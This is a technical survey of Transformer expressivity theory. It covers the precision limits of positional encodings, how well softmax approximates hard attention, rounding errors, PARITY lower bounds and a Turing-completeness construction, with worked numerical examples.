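A decoder can do this task without position codes because its mask hides later tokens. The token after the second a is the earliest one with two a's before it, and Li and Cotterell's logic for constant-precision decoders can express that condition. The logic can't express "the last token is an a", which a model can easily check if it can look up a position by its number.

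Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) showed in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* that the output of a Transformer without position codes depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input, so it treats ab, ba and aabb alike. It can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether the number of a's is even, since a and aa have the same proportions.

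With position codes and numbers of unlimited precision, the same architecture can carry out any computer program. Pérez and colleagues prove this by simulating a Turing machine, and the hard part is reading the tape. To read a cell, the decoder finds the latest step at which the machine visited that cell and copies the symbol the machine wrote then. The machine may have written the same symbol at thousands of steps, and only the step numbers distinguish them.

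### What has to grow with the length

A code of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ values, so it can distinguish at most $2^b$ positions. With 16 bits the limit is 65,536, so in a window of a million tokens at least 16 positions would have to share a code. For inputs of unlimited length, the number of bits therefore has to grow. The same limit applies to the dense codes that Ma and colleagues used in place of real vectors.

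Pérez and colleagues point out that if there are only finitely many codes, however long the input, each pairing of a token and a code acts like one letter of a larger alphabet, and the model's output again does not depend on the order of those letters. If the codes repeated every four positions, for example, swapping the tokens at positions 2 and 6 would not change an encoder's answer in exact arithmetic.

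The simplest code is the position number $i$ itself. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) leaves out position codes, partly because $i$ eventually exceeds any fixed precision.

The code $1/i$ stays between 0 and 1, but neighbouring codes get closer together as $i$ grows, and rounding eventually makes some of them equal. In bfloat16, which keeps 8 significant bits, this first happens at positions 190 and 191. The bfloat16 numbers between 1/256 and 1/128 are 1/32,768 apart. In those units, $1/190$ is 172.46 and $1/191$ is 171.56, so both round to 172. Around position 1,000, seven or eight positions share each bfloat16 value. In 32-bit floats, the first collision is at positions 11,864,338 and 11,864,339.

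Positional codes can fail even while they are distinct, because the model has to compare them in rounded arithmetic. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, tested the code from a 2024 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, which is the vector $(i, 1, -i, -1)$ scaled to length one. In exact arithmetic, each code has its largest dot product with itself. In bfloat16, the code for position 7 has a larger dot product with the code for position 6 than with itself, so a look-up returns the wrong symbol. The same error first appears at position 8 in half precision, 61 in 32-bit and 7,875 in 64-bit arithmetic.

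Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, needed a more specialised positional code to build a single Transformer that can run any program written in its prompt. One of its operations takes a list of steps, each −1, 0 or +1, and finds the earliest point at which the running total equals the final total. For the steps +1, +1, −1, the running totals are 1, 2 and 1, so the answer is the first position.

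An attention head scores each position by how well its total matches the final one. A match scores exactly 1, and a near miss can score as little as about $1/(2n^4)$ less, where $n$ is the length. To choose the earliest match, the model adds a bonus that favours early positions, and the bonus must be too small to lift a near miss above a true match. With positions numbered from 0, and $m$ short for $i+1$, Qiu and colleagues' bonus is built from

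$$p_i = 1 - \frac{m^2+m+1}{\sqrt{(m^2+1)(m^2+2m+2)}}$$

If $i$ is the last position, position $j$ gets the bonus $p_i/(j+1)$. For a list of 100 steps, $p_i$ is about five billionths. In 32-bit arithmetic, $1 + p_i$ rounds to 1 once the list has 54 steps, so the bonus is lost even if every other calculation is exact. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but Qiu and colleagues show that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the total length would be enough.

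Binary codes avoid these problems by using more coordinates for longer inputs. Brösamle and Eckstein give each binary digit of the position number its own coordinate, with 1 for the digit 1 and −1 for the digit 0. Twenty coordinates are enough for about a million positions, and each only has to store a sign. With $r$ digits, a code's dot product with itself is $r$ and its dot product with any other code is at most $r-2$, so the correct position scores at least 2 higher than any other at any input length.

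| Code for position $i$ | What grows with length $n$ | First failure in bfloat16 | First failure in 32-bit floats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i$ | Magnitude, and with it precision: about $\log_2 n$ significant bits | 256 and 257 share a code | 16,777,216 and 16,777,217 share a code |
| $1/i$ | Precision: about $\log_2 n$ significant bits | 190 and 191 share a code | 11,864,338 and 11,864,339 share a code |
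| $(i, 1, -i, -1)$, scaled to length one | Precision: about $4\log_2 n$ bits to compare codes | Look-up of 7 returns 6 | Look-up of 61 returns 60 |
| The bonus $p_i$ | Precision: a multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits | Lost beside 1 from 3 steps | Lost beside 1 from 54 steps |
| Binary digits | Width: $\log_2 n$ coordinates | None from rounding | None from rounding |

### The encodings that engineers use

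Learned absolute encodings store one trained vector for each position up to some maximum $N$, and the model adds that vector to the token's vector. The number of trained parameters grows with $N$. Sinusoidal encodings, used in the original 2017 Transformer, add sines and cosines of the position $i$ at many fixed frequencies, so they are defined at every position.

Relative encodings change the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ by an amount that depends on the distance $i-j$, instead of numbering the positions. The language model T5, for instance, learns one number for each distance and adds it to the score. Rotary encodings (RoPE) are also relative.

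Yun and colleagues' universality theorem relies on absolute codes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect*, proved that no such theorem holds for relative encodings that act only inside softmax. This is because, when all the tokens are identical, weights that add up to one make all the outputs identical too. Furuya and colleagues give the same reason for the clock $i/n$. If the input is ten identical tokens and the target is 10 at the first position and 0 at the others, the model can do no better than output 1 everywhere. Replacing the target of 10 with a larger number can make the error arbitrarily large, at any depth and width.

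Luo and colleagues let the relative term be any function of the input, so their theorem covers rotary encodings too.

Multiplying each softmax weight by a learned factor that depends on the distance between positions restores universality, because the weights no longer have to add up to one. This added only about 4,000 parameters to a language model with 151 million. A model with this change succeeded on two artificial tasks where the other encodings failed, one of which was to identify positions.

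Like the limit on the clock, the theorem rarely applies to deployed language models, because their text usually starts with a special token and the distance to that token gives the absolute position. The theorem also concerns a fixed input length, so, as Luo and colleagues note, it is compatible with experiments in which relative encodings handle unusually long inputs better than absolute ones.

### Do rotary codes repeat?

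RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $d$ at position $i$ by the angle $\theta_d\, i$. Conventionally, $\theta_d = 10000^{-2(d-1)/D}$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates, so the first pair rotates by one radian per position and later pairs rotate more slowly. In exact arithmetic, the first pair never returns to an earlier angle, because a full turn is $2\pi$ radians and $2\pi$ is irrational.

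Qiao and colleagues proved that the codes repeat if the model keeps only $q$ decimal places. In their version, the model adds the frequency to each angle at every position and subtracts a full turn whenever the angle reaches $2\pi$. With two decimal places, a full turn is 6.28, and the angle of the first pair moves by 1 per position. After 157 positions it has moved by 157, which is exactly 25 turns, so it is back where it started.

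If a pair moves $a$ units per position around a circle of $b$ units, it repeats every $b/\gcd(a,b)$ positions. All the pairs together repeat after the least common multiple of these periods, which is at most $b$. With seven decimal places, roughly the precision of a 32-bit float, the period is at most about 63 million positions. Qiao and colleagues use the lemma to prove that no fixed-precision Transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

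Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, conclude that conventional RoPE does not repeat. The disagreement comes from how they model the calculation. If software multiplies the position number by the frequency and then rounds, a fixed number format forces some positions to share a code, but the codes need not repeat at regular intervals.

Jerad and colleagues make codes repeat by storing one full period of rotations in a table. At constant precision, models with such codes recognise exactly the languages definable in Li and Cotterell's logic with added tests such as "this position number is even". One such language consists of the strings that repeat ab, with an a at every odd position and a b at every even one. Sinusoidal codes that repeat give the same class, so absolute and relative encodings are equally expressive in this setting. Conventional RoPE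 gives the more limited ability to look back a fixed number of steps, as long as rounding preserves the difference in scores.

Their experiments with trained models fit this account. On languages that need those tests, models with suitable repeating codes handled longer strings than they had seen in training. Models with conventional RoPE did not do this for strings of even length or for repetitions of ab, whichever value was tried for the base (10,000 in the formula above). On a language that depends on the previous symbol, conventional RoPE stayed perfectly accurate on longer strings than no encoding did at six of the seven bases. On a language that depends on what occurred anywhere earlier, all seven bases did worse than no encoding. Repeated codes therefore help with some of these languages, although the constructions that number positions require every code to be distinct.

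### Binary positions from rotary angles

A periodic positional encoding can still give every position in the window a distinct code if its period is longer than the window. Brösamle and Eckstein compute the binary digits of each position using RoPE, with frequencies chosen so that successive pairs of coordinates rotate by a half, a quarter, an eighth of a turn per position, and so on. A flag marks the first token, and positions are numbered from 0.

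1. The first layer finds the even positions. Half a turn per position lines a token up with the first token if the distance is even, and points it the opposite way if the distance is odd. The scores make even positions attend to the first token and copy its flag, while odd positions attend to other tokens and copy a zero.
2. Each later layer repeats the test with the next slower pair, among the positions that the previous layer marked. This finds the multiples of 4, then of 8, and so on.
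3. To find the digit worth $2^k$, a position attends to the nearest multiple of $2^k$ at or before it. If that is also a multiple of $2^{k+1}$, the digit is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

Position 13 gets its binary code from the nearest multiples of 8, 4 and 2 at or below 13. The multiple of 8 is 8, which is not a multiple of 16, so the first digit is 1. The multiple of 4 is 12, which is not a multiple of 8, so the second digit is 1. The multiple of 2 is 12, which is a multiple of 4, so the third digit is 0. Since 13 is odd, the last digit is 1, and the code is 1101.

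Numbering a million positions this way takes 21 layers with two heads each and vectors of 43 coordinates. The slowest pair takes four times the window's length to complete a turn, so the codes don't repeat inside the window. The bits needed per number grow only like $\log\log n$, although Brösamle and Eckstein just sketch the part of the proof that deals with rounding. They think trained models probably don't use RoPE this way. The result shows that rotary angles contain enough information to number positions at low precision, given suitable frequencies and a marked first token.

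### Positions that training never reached

Position codes can be distinct and still be useless to a trained model, and a learned table of position vectors is the clearest case. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) considers a model that must attend a fixed number of positions back and is trained only on inputs up to a certain length. The vectors for later positions never affect the training loss, so they keep their random initial values, or shrink if training uses weight decay. On a long enough input, the query position and its target both have untrained vectors, and the attention head finds the target only by chance. Stretching or interpolating the trained table does not restore accuracy.

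Sinusoidal codes exist at every position and deteriorate more gradually, but models that use them often do poorly on longer inputs as well. The same can happen with RoPE. Brösamle and Eckstein trained decoders with RoPE on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and the models' output became incoherent well beyond their training lengths. This doesn't show that the position codes were the cause, because longer solutions also leave more room for other errors.

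Changing only the position numbers is a better test of whether unfamiliar codes cause failures on longer inputs. The 2023 paper *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* gave short training inputs position numbers drawn from a much longer range, and the models then did better on longer inputs. Because the training inputs were not lengthened, the improvement suggests that unfamiliar codes caused part of the failure. The tests covered only synthetic tasks, and the paper also attributes failure to attention becoming less sharply focused as inputs grow, which this method does not fix.

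Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw random real numbers instead of whole ones as positions. Their method works with sinusoidal codes, RoPE and ALiBi, a relative encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. It improved results on tasks with input lengths not seen in training and on commonsense reasoning benchmarks.

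The effect of unfamiliar codes also depends on the task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies absolute codes and an idealised learner that knows the correct answers on the whole training distribution. It proves that the learner succeeds on longer inputs whenever the target function needs only limited information about position.

Some tasks, such as induction, do not need distinct position codes. In induction, a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) fits one attention head to the rule "attend to the previous token" at a short length, using only the position codes, and calculates whether the rule still holds at longer lengths. This calculation does not apply to induction, which can carry over to longer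 inputs by matching content, even at lengths where the theory gives a score of zero to solutions that use only position codes.

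## Exact selection by attention, and what softmax does instead

Distinct position codes help only if attention can use them to select a position. To copy the token at position 7, a head has to give that position all or nearly all of its weight. Hard attention gives it all of the weight by definition, while softmax does so only approximately.

Proofs usually assume hard attention because exact look-ups can be chained. If a layer copies exactly 1 or 0, the next layer can use the result as if it were an input, and the proof can treat layers like lines of a program. If softmax instead gives 90% of the weight to a target position holding 1 and the rest to positions holding 0, the head returns 0.9. When that number becomes part of a query, the next layer's scores are slightly wrong too, and the error can grow from layer to layer. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and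 colleagues, 2024) lists several discrete tasks, such as matching brackets, that researchers had solved with average-hard attention, though for many of them no softmax construction was known.

The assumption also has some empirical support. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) cites analyses of trained models in which the most important heads focus on a few positions.

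### How far apart the scores must be

How close scaling up the scores brings softmax to hard attention depends on the separation $b$, the gap between the highest score and the next highest distinct score. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that for $n$ positions, the differences between the softmax weights and the average-hard weights add up to at most

$$2n\,e^{-b}$$

A position that scores at least $b$ below the maximum gets at most $e^{-b}$ times the weight of a top-scoring position, so its weight is at most $e^{-b}$. There are fewer than $n$ such positions, so their total weight is less than $n e^{-b}$. The top-scoring positions have that much less total weight than under exact selection, so the absolute differences in weight across all positions sum to less than $2n e^{-b}$.

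For a total difference of 0.01, $b$ must be at least $\ln(200n)$. That is about 12.2 for 1,000 positions and 19.1 for a million, so the requirement grows slowly with length. The difficulty is that many position codes produce scores that are much closer together than this. If position $i$ has the code $i/n$, for example, a head can look up position $t$ by giving each position $j$ the score

$$2\cdot\frac{t}{n}\cdot\frac{j}{n} - \left(\frac{j}{n}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{t}{n}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{t-j}{n}\right)^2$$

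The target scores highest, but its neighbours score only $1/n^2$ lower. The table gives the factor by which the scores must grow for three kinds of code.

| Position code | Separation | Factor for 1,000 positions | Factor for 1,000,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits, as −1 and 1 | 2 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| $i/n$ | $1/n^2$ | 12 million | $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| $(i, 1, -i, -1)$, scaled to length one | about $1/(2n^4)$ | $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

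These factors are somewhat pessimistic for $i/n$, because the bound treats all the positions except the target as if they had the second-highest score, and most score much lower. Yang and colleagues prove a better bound for scores that fall by at least $g$ with every step away from the target. The error in the head's output is then at most $4e^{-g}$ times the largest value, whatever the length. An error of 0.01 needs $g$ of about 6, so the factors for $i/n$ fall to 6 million and $6 \times 10^{12}$, but they still grow with the square of the length.

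Numbers of this size are well within the range of common formats, but rounding may erase the differences between them. With a factor of $1.9 \times 10^{13}$, the scores for a target near the end of a million-token input are also around $1.9 \times 10^{13}$. Neighbouring 32-bit floats are about two million apart at that size, so a gap of 19 is lost. For 1,000 positions, the scores are around 12 million, where 32-bit floats are 1 apart, so the gap of 12 is preserved.

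### Four ways to keep attention sharp

Yang and colleagues look for simulations that cover a whole class of hard-attention models and use the same weights at every input length. A lemma by Hahn limits what such simulations can do. In a softmax Transformer with fixed weights, bounded position codes and feed-forward layers that amplify differences by at most a bounded factor, changing one input token changes any output by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the input length. With average-hard attention, one token can change the output by a constant amount at any length.

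Each known way round the lemma gives up one of its conditions:

- Temperature scaling divides the scores by a number that gets smaller as the input gets longer.
- Position codes may grow with the length, which makes the scores grow too.
- A rounding step between layers removes small errors, but the network that does the rounding may have to grow with the length.
- Layer normalisation, in its original form, rescales every vector to a standard size, so it can magnify a tiny difference by any factor.

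Yang and colleagues develop temperature scaling and growing position codes. They show that softmax can approximate any average-hard Transformer with the same weights, at a temperature not much below the separation of its scores. In published constructions, the separation is generally about $1/n^k$ for a small $k$, so the scaling factors are often powers of the length, as they are for the codes $i/n$. Position codes that grow with the length can replace this scaling. To attend to the previous position, a model can use bounded codes with a temperature of order $1/n$, or codes as large as $n$ with ordinary softmax. For a logic that can count, the codes reach order $n^2$ at temperature $1/n$, or $n^3$ with ordinary softmax.

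Hard attention that selects a single position also needs a rule for ties. To choose the leftmost of several tied positions among $n$, Yang and colleagues subtract $j/(2n)$ from the score of position $j$. This penalty is never more than one half, so if the highest score originally exceeds all lower scores by at least 1, the tied positions stay ahead of the rest. Each tied position now leads the next by at least $1/(2n)$, and multiplying all the scores by $2gn$ increases that lead to at least $g$. For 1,000 positions and $g = 6$, the factor is 12,000.

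If the separation is constant, much less scaling is enough. Multiplying the scores by $\ln n$ changes the bound from $2ne^{-b}$ to $2n^{1-b}$, which shrinks with input length if $b$ is above 1. With $b = 2$, the error is at most 0.002 for 1,000 positions and 0.000002 for a million. Yang and colleagues cite two experimental studies in which a temperature of order $1/\log n$ improved results on longer inputs.

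A deployed model has a fixed window size, so its query and key matrices can include the scaling factor needed for the longest input, and it doesn't need a temperature that varies with the input. The remaining questions are how large that factor has to be and whether the number format can handle it.

### Rounding errors away between layers

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid large factors by designing the hard-attention model for the conversion. All its stored activations, including the binary position codes, are −1, 0 or 1, so the dot product of a query and a key is a whole number. After the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, two different scores are at least $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$ apart, or about 0.09 for keys of 128 coordinates. Multiplying the query and key matrices each by $c$ multiplies this separation by $c^2$.

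If the hardware computes attention weights exactly and rounds only the activations, the conversion only needs a large enough $c$. In the proof, each layer can multiply the error by up to $48\,d\,d_{\text{ff}} + 12$, where $d$ is the vector size and $d_{\text{ff}}$ is the number of hidden units in the feed-forward part. In a model of GPT-3's size, with 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 coordinates and 49,152 hidden units, that factor is about 30 billion per layer. The initial error shrinks exponentially in $c^2$, so $c^2$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the total factor across all layers. For this model, the proof's formula gives a $c$ of about 230.

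Real hardware also rounds the attention weights, and no value of $c$ removes that error. If three positions tie, each should get a weight of 1/3, which no binary format can store exactly. Brösamle and Eckstein therefore add a feed-forward part after every attention step. It maps anything between −1/4 and 1/4 to 0, anything between 3/4 and 5/4 to 1, and anything between −5/4 and −3/4 to −1. This removes any error of up to 1/4, so the next layer starts from exact values and errors don't accumulate.

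The error budget of a quarter is split equally between softmax and the rounding of the attention weights. Keeping the softmax error within one eighth requires a separation of $\ln(96n)$, and a format with four mantissa bits keeps the rounding error within the other eighth. For 65,536 tokens and keys of 128 coordinates, $c$ has to be only about 13.3. For a million tokens, it would be about 14.4.

This turns each original layer into two. A 96-layer model of GPT-3's size is then deep enough for contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, and a million tokens would take 116 layers. Bfloat16 would be precise enough for contexts of about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$ tokens. The scaled code $(i, 1, -i, -1)$, by contrast, fails at position 7 in bfloat16 because the dot products for positions 6 and 7 differ by only about 0.0003, while the format stores the largest coordinates in steps of about 0.004.

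#### Why the set of allowed values must be small

The cleaning function is a staircase, flat around each allowed value and rising between them. A feed-forward layer can build each rise from two hidden units. For example, Yang and colleagues use $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34)$, which is 0 up to 1/4 and 1 from 3/4 upwards. Three allowed values need two rises, or four units per coordinate. If a coordinate could hold any whole number from 0 to a million, it would need a million rises and two million units, about 40 times as many as a feed-forward layer of GPT-3 has. Extra layers can reduce the width, but then the depth depends on the input length.

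Allowed values that are close together are also harder to restore. If a coordinate holds a position as $i/n$, the attention step must be accurate to within $1/(2n)$ for any rounding step to identify the right value. This is the main reason the method doesn't carry over directly to earlier constructions that store whole positions in single numbers.

The proof also relies on the fact that whenever several positions tie for the highest score, they all hold the same value, so averaging them returns that value. The model never uses attention to compute the fraction of positions that hold a 1, because the result could be any fraction and the cleaning step would destroy it. A model that counts by averaging, as softmax models for MAJORITY do, needs some other protection against errors. Because tied positions hold the same value, each query could also read just one of them without changing the result.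 Brösamle and Eckstein connect this to the sparse attention that engineers use to save computation.

### Written tokens discard small errors

When a decoder writes a chain of thought and always picks the highest-scoring token, it rounds the result of each pass to one token from a finite list. The next pass reads that token's stored vector, which doesn't depend on the exact scores. Errors can therefore build up across the layers of one pass, but not from one written token to the next. In Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, by contrast, every pop multiplies an existing error by four.

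If every score is off by at most $\delta$, the best token can lose $\delta$ and its rival can gain $\delta$, so the choice is safe as long as the margin between them is more than $2\delta$. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, the scores are whole numbers and the margin is at least 1, so score errors below one half are harmless. The error allowed in each coordinate is much smaller, because a score adds up contributions from all the coordinates. When they convert the model without cleaning steps, they keep the error in each coordinate below $1/(4d)$ in their proof, which is about 0.00002 for 12,288 coordinates.

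A chain of thought removes errors too small to change a token. If an error does change a token, later passes treat the wrong token as correct, so the error persists unless the model goes back and checks its work.

Sampling weakens this protection. Chatbots often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a token with a margin of 1 over a single rival still loses to it 27% of the time. Keeping the risk of any such error below 1% over 10,000 tokens requires a margin of about 14. A model can raise a constant margin of 1 to 14 by multiplying all its output scores by 14, but a margin that shrinks as the input grows is harder to fix.

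### Parity

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so PARITY is a hard test for a model that attends to few positions. Hahn proved that Transformers whose attention selects exactly one position cannot recognise it. For any such model, one can fix at most a tenth of the input bits, or any smaller positive fraction, so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits, where $c$ does not grow with the length. If the string is long enough, at least one of the remaining bits has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong.

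The fixed bits determine where the heads attend. For example, if a head's highest possible score goes to a 1 at position 5, setting that bit to 1 makes the head attend there regardless of the other bits. Hahn fixes bits one layer at a time, keeping their number small. The proof allows unlimited precision and makes no assumptions about the feed-forward parts. It also applies to recognizing strings of correctly matched brackets, but not to recognizing strings of only 1s, because a single 0 anywhere rules a string out and one head can attend to it.

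Softmax models can recognise PARITY because they can average. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed such a model in 2022, but Yang and colleagues point out that its gap between accepting and rejecting approaches zero as the input grows. Hahn's lemma shows that this is unavoidable for fixed weights and bounded codes.

Two layers in which every position attends equally to all $n$ tokens are enough to show how this happens. Positions are numbered from 0, position 0 holds a start marker, and $k$ is the number of 1s. The code for position $i$ gives $i/n$, $1/n$ and whether $i$ is even.

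1. The first attention step averages the bits, so every position receives $k/n$.
2. The feed-forward part compares $k/n$ with the position's own $i/n$. At the one position where they match, it outputs $1/n$ if $i$ is even and $-1/n$ if $i$ is odd. Everywhere else it outputs 0.
3. The second attention step averages these outputs, which gives $1/n^2$ if $k$ is even and $-1/n^2$ if $k$ is odd.

With eight tokens and three 1s, position 3 outputs −1/8, and the average is −1/64. In exact arithmetic the sign is right at every length, but at 1,000 tokens the result is a millionth away from zero. If the model uses it as the logit of "even" minus the logit of "odd", the two answers get probabilities of 50.000025% and 49.999975%. Always picking the likelier answer gives a perfect score, while sampling is right about half the time.

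The tiny output is also useless to any later layer that needs an input of 0 or 1. A few more layers could multiply it by a million, which would restore a margin of 1 at 1,000 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens the margin would be only 0.01. One fixed model can therefore recognise PARITY with a comfortable margin at every length up to its window, but no model of this kind keeps that margin at all lengths.

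Layer normalisation could get around this by rescaling the $\pm 1/n^2$ to $\pm 1$ at any length, provided the vector contains nothing else. But software usually adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and this caps the magnification.

### One changed token in a long input

Qiao and colleagues bound the effect of one changed token by $C(\ln n)^{L-1}/n$, a more precise version of Hahn's lemma for decoders with rotary positions. If all attention scores lie between $-S$ and $S$, no token can get more than $e^{2S}/j$ of the weight at position $j$. After one layer, a changed token therefore alters the vector at each later position $j$ by an amount of order $1/j$. In the second layer, the last position, $n$, averages over these altered vectors. The sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows like $\ln n$, so the effect becomes $\ln n / n$, and every further layer multiplies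 it by another $\ln n$.

The rate can't be improved in general. Qiao and colleagues build a model in which every head spreads its weight evenly and each layer adds the average to its input. In this model, changing the first token's vector by one unit changes the vector at position 1,000 by 0.001 after one layer and by about 0.0095 after two.

The constant $C$ makes the theorem much less useful in practice. With scores between −10 and 10, the bound on a single token's weight is $e^{20}/j$, which is above 1 until the input has about 485 million tokens. This agrees with the calculation for hard attention, where a separation of 19.1 is enough to single out one position among a million. The proof introduces such a factor at every layer, so for two layers $C$ contains $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. At a million tokens, the bound therefore permits any change. It is informative only when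 heads spread their weight widely, or when inputs are far longer than current context windows.

### Fixed confidence

Arithmetic belongs to a class of problems that a fixed decoder cannot get right at every length if it must choose every token by a fixed margin, which Qiao and colleagues call its confidence. Their theorem covers every problem with infinitely many inputs for which changing at most about $n^\alpha$ of the $n$ tokens, for some $\alpha$ below 1, changes the correct answer. PARITY and arithmetic both qualify because changing a single token is enough.

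A pair of arithmetic expressions shows why the chain of thought doesn't help. If $A$ is a very long expression built by repeatedly adding 0, as in ((0+0)+0), then $(A+1)$ equals 1 and $(A*1)$ equals 0, although the two expressions differ in only one symbol. The model's outputs for them must therefore differ at some token. Before the first such token, the generated text is the same in both cases, so the two contexts still differ in one symbol and are at least as long as the original expressions. By the bound, the scores are almost equal. But the model has to choose different tokens in the two contexts, each by a fixed margin, which is impossible once the expression is long enough.

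The argument depends on scores staying within a fixed range. It fails for a model that multiplies its scores by $\ln n$, because the bound on one token's weight becomes $n^{2S}/n$, which is at least 1, and so no constraint, when $S$ is at least one half. It can also fail when position codes grow with the input. The decoder in the theorem has no layer normalisation, whereas deployed models do. With the usual small constant in the denominator, normalisation stretches differences by a limited factor, so a similar bound should hold with a larger $C$.

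Qiao and colleagues suggest that the theorem matters in practice, because sampled outputs become unreliable when long inputs lower the model's confidence. The effect is real, but the size of $C$ makes it doubtful that it matters in current context windows.

### Probability zero after training

A model that always picks the highest-scoring token needs no margin, so the theorem on fixed confidence doesn't apply to it. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training finds a model that is right at every length with probability zero. They make three assumptions:

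- The problem is one of those covered by the theorem on fixed confidence.
- Training produces weights from an absolutely continuous distribution, which means that no single value of a weight, and no set of weights with zero volume, has a positive probability.
- A rule fixed in advance allows only a limited number of chains of thought for each input. If one changed token is enough to change the answer, this number must grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}/(\ln n)^{(L-1)/2}$.

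Suppose the output layer of the two-layer model for PARITY adds a constant bias $\beta$, so that the model compares $\pm 1/n^2 + \beta$ with zero. Only $\beta = 0$ gives the right answer at every length, and a continuous random process has zero probability of producing exactly that value. If $\beta$ is one millionth, for example, the model misclassifies odd strings as even once they exceed 1,000 tokens.

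The general proof applies the same argument to any weights. It holds everything fixed except the output biases and considers two inputs that differ in a few tokens but have different correct answers. Their scores are almost equal, so the model gets both right only if the difference between two biases lies in a narrow interval. The width of this interval goes to zero as the inputs get longer. If each input has $f$ permitted chains of thought, there are up to $f^2$ pairs of chains, each with its own interval. The proof works only if the total width of these intervals also goes to zero, which limits the number of chains.

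The result depends heavily on requiring correctness at every length. For inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, any $\beta$ within a millionth of zero works for PARITY. If training left $\beta$ spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the chance of it landing in that range would be one in 100,000, which is small but not zero. Training also doesn't set $\beta$ at random, since every mistake on a training example pushes it in the right direction.

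The limit on chains of thought is reasonable for a model trained to follow one fixed calculation format, and the theorem covers step-by-step arithmetic in such a format. The limit is much less reasonable for a model that reasons in free text, because the number of acceptable chains grows very quickly with their length. A model that always picks the top token writes only one chain per input, but the theorem requires the list of permitted chains before training begins. The proof also uses output biases, which many current language models don't have, so for those models it would need another adjustable quantity in their place.

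The assumption about the distribution fails for any model on real hardware. A number format has finitely many values, so a bias of exactly 0 has a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the bound on one changed token also fails at finite precision, because rounding can turn a tiny difference into a full step of the number format, which later layers can amplify. For fixed precision they rely on a separate proof, based on repeating rotary codes, that requires no assumption about training.

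## Turing-completeness: one fixed model or a family that grows

The first proof that Transformers are Turing-complete relies on exact selection and on a distinct code for every position. Pérez and colleagues published it in 2019, and *Attention is Turing Complete* (Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic, 2021) gives a fuller version with a bound on the precision. The proof uses the original Transformer design, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, attending to the encoder's vectors and its own earlier tokens. For any Turing machine, the proof constructs a model of this kind that writes a log of the machine's run, one token per step.

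### A log of the machine's run

The token for a step records the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the direction of its previous move. It doesn't record the tape. A machine with 10 states and 4 symbols therefore needs at most 120 different tokens (the direction is left, right or "none yet"). The model computes each new token in three decoder layers:

1. The first layer's feed-forward part contains the machine's rules. It turns the current state and symbol into the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
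2. The second layer attends equally to all steps so far and averages their moves, counting a move right as 1 and a move left as −1. The head starts at cell 0, so the sum of the moves is the number of the cell it visits next. The average is that number divided by the number of steps.
3. The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

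The position codes $1/i$ and $1/i^2$ are needed for the third layer. Number the steps from 0, and write $c_j$ for the cell that the head visited at step $j$. At step $i$, the query and the key for step $j$ have the dot product

$$\frac{1}{(i+1)(j+1)}\left(c_{i+1} - c_j + \frac{1}{3(i+1)(j+1)}\right)$$

and hard attention selects the step for which this is closest to zero. If step $j$ visited a different cell, the difference $c_{i+1} - c_j$ is at least 1 in size. If it visited the same cell, only the small last term is left. That term shrinks as $j$ grows, so the latest visit wins.

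Suppose the head has visited cells 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and moves to cell 1 next:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance of the dot product from zero | 0.2133 | 0.0033 | 0.0652 | 0.0008 | 0.0395 |

The formula selects step 3, the latest visit to cell 1. If the head is about to enter a cell for the first time, all the cells it has visited lie to the left of that cell, and the formula selects the most recent step. The head moves at every step, so the most recent step is never a visit to the next cell. The model can therefore recognise this case and output a blank. While the machine is still reading its input, the decoder instead copies symbols from the encoder.

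The model has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For the machine with 10 states and 4 symbols, each vector has 47 numbers.

### What the proof assumes

The lookup needs very precise arithmetic. If the machine visited cell 100 twice, two steps apart, at around step 1,000, the two dot products differ by about $1.3 \times 10^{-15}$, and the model computes each one by subtracting terms of about $10^{-4}$. The subtraction must therefore be accurate to about 11 significant digits, but a 32-bit floating-point number keeps about seven.

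Pérez and colleagues assume rational numbers of any length and say their proof needs hard attention in its current form. The proof also uses a scoring function that real models don't have (the negative absolute value of the dot product) and feed-forward parts with more than the usual two layers.

The proof also assumes a context window that never drops a token. The tape exists only as entries scattered through the log, so at step 1,000,000 the model may need the symbol from a cell that the head last visited at step 5.

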